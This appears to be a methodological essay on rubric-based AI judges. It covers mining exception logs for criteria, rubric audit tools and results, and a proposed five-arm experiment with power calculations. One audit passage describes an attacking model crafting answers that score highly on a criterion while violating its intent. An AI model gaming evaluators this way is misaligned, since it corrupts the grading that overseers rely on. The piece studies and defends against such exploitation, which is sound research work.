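If the log contains twelve exceptions about dangerous batteries, battery safety belongs in the rubric. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out that an evaluator can't apply a criterion that its rubric doesn't contain. It also argues that choosing among possible criteria is a bigger obstacle than thinking of them. A log will therefore probably yield many more criteria than a rubric should hold. It makes sense to rank them by how often each reason comes up and how often the departures it supported turned out to be right.

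Existing tools do parts of this. *Rubricon* (2026) gives a model instructions for turning something a rubric misses into a new criterion. The model should skip anything the rubric already covers and anything vague, purely stylistic or impossible to grade objectively. It should also split broad points into separate criteria. "Tells the customer not to post a damaged battery" would pass these tests, but "shows more care" would be too vague.

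*RubricArmor* (2026) adds a second check. A reviewing model receives the old and new criteria, the answer that exposed the fault, and the grades under both versions. It approves the change only if each criterion tests one thing, contains the facts needed to judge it, and doesn't reward the same quality as another criterion.

Some change in the criteria is normal. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes an earlier finding by Shankar and colleagues (2024), called criteria drift, that people need criteria to grade answers, but grading answers changes the criteria they want. However, a developer could keep revising the rubric until the favoured model wins. To prevent this, the developer can revise it at set times, regrade every answer under the new version and test that version on answers not used in the revision.

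### What rubric audits can and can't fix

The most complete audit, by Roy and colleagues, checks a rubric in four ways. First, three AI models vote on whether each criterion is well formed, for example whether it measures a single behaviour. Second, the audit measures how steady the scores are across different judges, repeated runs and paraphrases of the rubric. Third, it measures how well the rubric helps a judge predict human preferences. Fourth, an attacking model writes answers meant to score highly on a criterion while violating its purpose. An attack succeeds if the judge gives the answer at least 7 out of 10 and a separate model, which isn't shown that score, confirms the violation.

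No source of rubrics came out best on everything. Roy and colleagues repaired the weaknesses they found in two ways. First, they dropped criteria on which people's preferred answers didn't usually score higher, which raised the judges' accuracy from 65.0% to 68.6%. Second, they rewrote criteria that were easy to exploit by adding a clause about what not to reward, capping the score when something essential was missing, or replacing an abstract word with something visible in the answer. They kept a rewrite only if it made the criterion harder to exploit without much loss of agreement between judges. In the main version, successful attacks fell from 46.4% to 36.0%.

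That second repair made the rubrics harder to exploit but no better at predicting preferences, with accuracy at 64.9%. The attack figures are also approximate, because human annotators confirmed only 73% of the violations the checking model flagged.

Agreement between judges is an even less reliable guide to whether a repair worked. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five AI judges grade summaries, medical conversations and other dialogues. They found the parts of each rubric that the judges disagreed on most and had another model rewrite them. As a control, they had the same number of other parts rewritten in the same way. On the summaries, the targeted rewriting raised agreement between the judges by 0.069, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, and the control rewriting produced almost none of that gain. But the judges' agreement with human experts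 didn't detectably change (the estimate was −0.007), and on the other two datasets neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

Clearer wording evidently made the judges interpret the rubric more like one another, but not necessarily as the experts did. A developer could use the same kind of control to test whether an exception log improves a rubric, by comparing criteria based on frequent reasons with an equal number based on reasons that came up only once.

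### An experiment with five arms

None of these tools tests whether a judge is right when it departs from its rubric. A design that would test this starts with pairs of answers in which exactly one is correct, or in which experts judging blind have chosen the better one. The same judge then picks a winner from each pair in five ways.

| Arm | What the judge does | What decides the winner |
|---|---|---|
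| Verdict only | Reads the rubric and both answers | The judge's verdict |
| One call | Scores all the criteria, then gives a verdict | The judge's verdict |
| Separate criteria | Scores each answer on each criterion in its own call | The formula |
| Logged exceptions | Sees those scores and the total, and may depart with a reason | The formula, unless the judge departs |
| Capped exceptions | Does the same and rates how serious each omission is | The formula, except for the most serious departures, up to 5% of pairs |

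The last three arms share one set of criterion scores, so any difference between them comes from the departures. The capped arm needs no new calls if the judge rates the seriousness of each departure in the previous arm, because a program can then keep the highest-rated ones. The size of the cap is arbitrary, but it must be set before anyone sees which departures were right.

Without collecting more data, researchers can also apply the formula to the scores from the one-call arm and compare the result with the judge's verdict from the same call. This would be a close equivalent of the hiring studies, which research on AI judges still lacks.

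The rubric has to suit the outcome. If the outcome is a correct answer and the rubric gives half the weight to tone, the formula will do worse simply because the rubric weights the wrong things. Verified answers are the best measure of the outcome where they exist. For work such as legal memos, at least two experts should grade independently, without seeing the AI scores or the log. Asking them how much work the memo needs before it could go to a client might favour holistic judging less than asking for a general impression, although this suggestion too is untested.

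In half of the pairs, the researchers should delete an important criterion from the rubric, which deliberately creates broken-leg cases. A judge with real insight should depart from the rubric more often when a criterion is missing, name that criterion and usually be right. If it departs just as often from the complete rubric, it's probably following a general preference.

### Separating noise from steady departures

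A judge that departs from the formula once may not do so again, so the researchers should hold the criterion scores fixed and run the exception call five times per pair, with answer A first in three runs and B first in two. A departure counts as steady if it appears in at least four runs. A judge that always picks the first answer can't meet that standard. Pan and colleagues found position bias in one judge, GLM-4-9B, which reversed its pick when the answers swapped places in 766 of 1,345 cases where neither answer was better on everything.

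If a judge departs from its rubric at random 10% of the time, it has only about a 0.05% chance of appearing to depart consistently on a given pair. That chance rises to 19% on a pair where the judge is equally likely to follow the rubric or depart from it, so close pairs need more runs.

Comparisons between methods need the same kind of baseline as the reruns that showed how much separate calls actually changed verdicts. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* runs its judges five times to measure random variation, and separately measures how much their judgments change when only the formatting of an answer changes.

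For each arm, the researchers would record:

- accuracy against the outcome
- how often the verdict departs from the formula, in single runs and steadily
- the share of departures that are right
- the reasons given, and whether each names something the rubric really lacks
- cost

Where answers have graded outcomes instead of a single winner, the break-even rule gives the equivalent test.

### How many overridden pairs?

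The logged-exceptions arm gives the same winner as the formula except where the judge departs. When exactly one answer in a pair is right, each departure either corrects an error or creates one. Exceptions therefore help if more than 50% of them are right:

change in accuracy = share of pairs overridden × (2 × share of overrides that are right − 1)

Suppose the formula is right on 1,600 of 2,000 pairs. The judge overrides it on 194 pairs, correcting 116 errors and creating 78. The overrides are right about 60% of the time and raise the total to 1,638, so accuracy goes from 80.0% to 81.9%. If those accuracies came from two separate samples of 2,000 pairs, the difference could easily be chance. The 116 to 78 split is much stronger evidence that the overrides help, because it leaves out the 1,806 pairs on which the two methods agree.

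Before the experiment, the researchers need to know how many overridden pairs would reliably distinguish a judge that is right 60% of the time from one that is right 50% of the time. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real, the usual approximation is

n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

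An exact test needs slightly more. The number depends heavily on how good the overrides are.

| Overrides that are right | Overridden pairs needed | Total pairs if the judge overrides 10% | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 783 | 7,830 | +1 point |
| 60% | 194 | 1,940 | +2 points |
| 65% | 85 | 850 | +3 points |
| 70% | 47 | 470 | +4 points |

The 10% override rate is a guess. A pilot of a few hundred pairs would show the real rate, which may be much lower once the judge has to give a reason for each override. Testing complete and incomplete rubrics separately requires enough overrides for each type. Each of the 194 overrides should come from a different question, and five runs of the same pair count as one pair.

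Errors in the experts' choices also increase the number of overridden pairs the study needs. If the experts choose the wrong answer 10% of the time at random, overrides that are right 60% of the time will appear right 58% of the time, and the study will need about 305 pairs.

Running the whole evaluation five times on 2,000 pairs with five criteria takes about 130,000 calls. Each run uses 13 calls per pair, with ten to score both answers on each criterion and one each for the verdict-only, one-call and exception arms. Han and Kim made almost exactly that many calls in total in 24 hours for $237. Their judges mostly returned very short outputs, so judges that reason at length about legal memos would cost a good deal more.

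### What the results would mean

If the formula is more accurate than the judge's verdict when both come from the same call, AI judges share the human weakness in combining scores into a verdict, and developers should stop asking for one. If the verdict is more accurate, the judge is using something that the formula misses or weights badly, and the half with the deleted criterion should help show which. If the two are about equally accurate, the formula is still the better choice for most purposes because anyone can check it.

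If scoring each criterion in a separate call works better than applying the formula to the one-call scores, that would suggest that an overall impression had distorted the one-call scores. It would also be stronger evidence than exists now that separate calls are worth their price. If the verdict-only arm does best, the problem is the rubric or the judge's ability to apply it, and no method of adding up the scores is likely to help much.

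The exceptions could turn out in several ways.

| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Significantly more than half are right, even with the complete rubric | Keep exceptions, and look for criteria in the log |
| More than half are right only when a criterion is missing | Use exceptions to repair rubrics, then rely on the formula |
| About half are right | Exceptions add work and inconsistency but no accuracy |
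| Significantly fewer than half are right | The hiring pattern holds, so ban exceptions |
| Capped exceptions beat unlimited ones | The judge has some insight but uses it too freely |
| Steady departures are right more often than single ones | Average several runs before allowing an exception |

If 20 of 36 exceptions are right, the result is inconclusive. The observed share is 56%, but the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%, so the researchers couldn't say whether the judge's exceptions are usually right. They could say that exceptions were rare, and that even if all 36 had been right, accuracy on 2,000 pairs would have risen by only 1.8 points.
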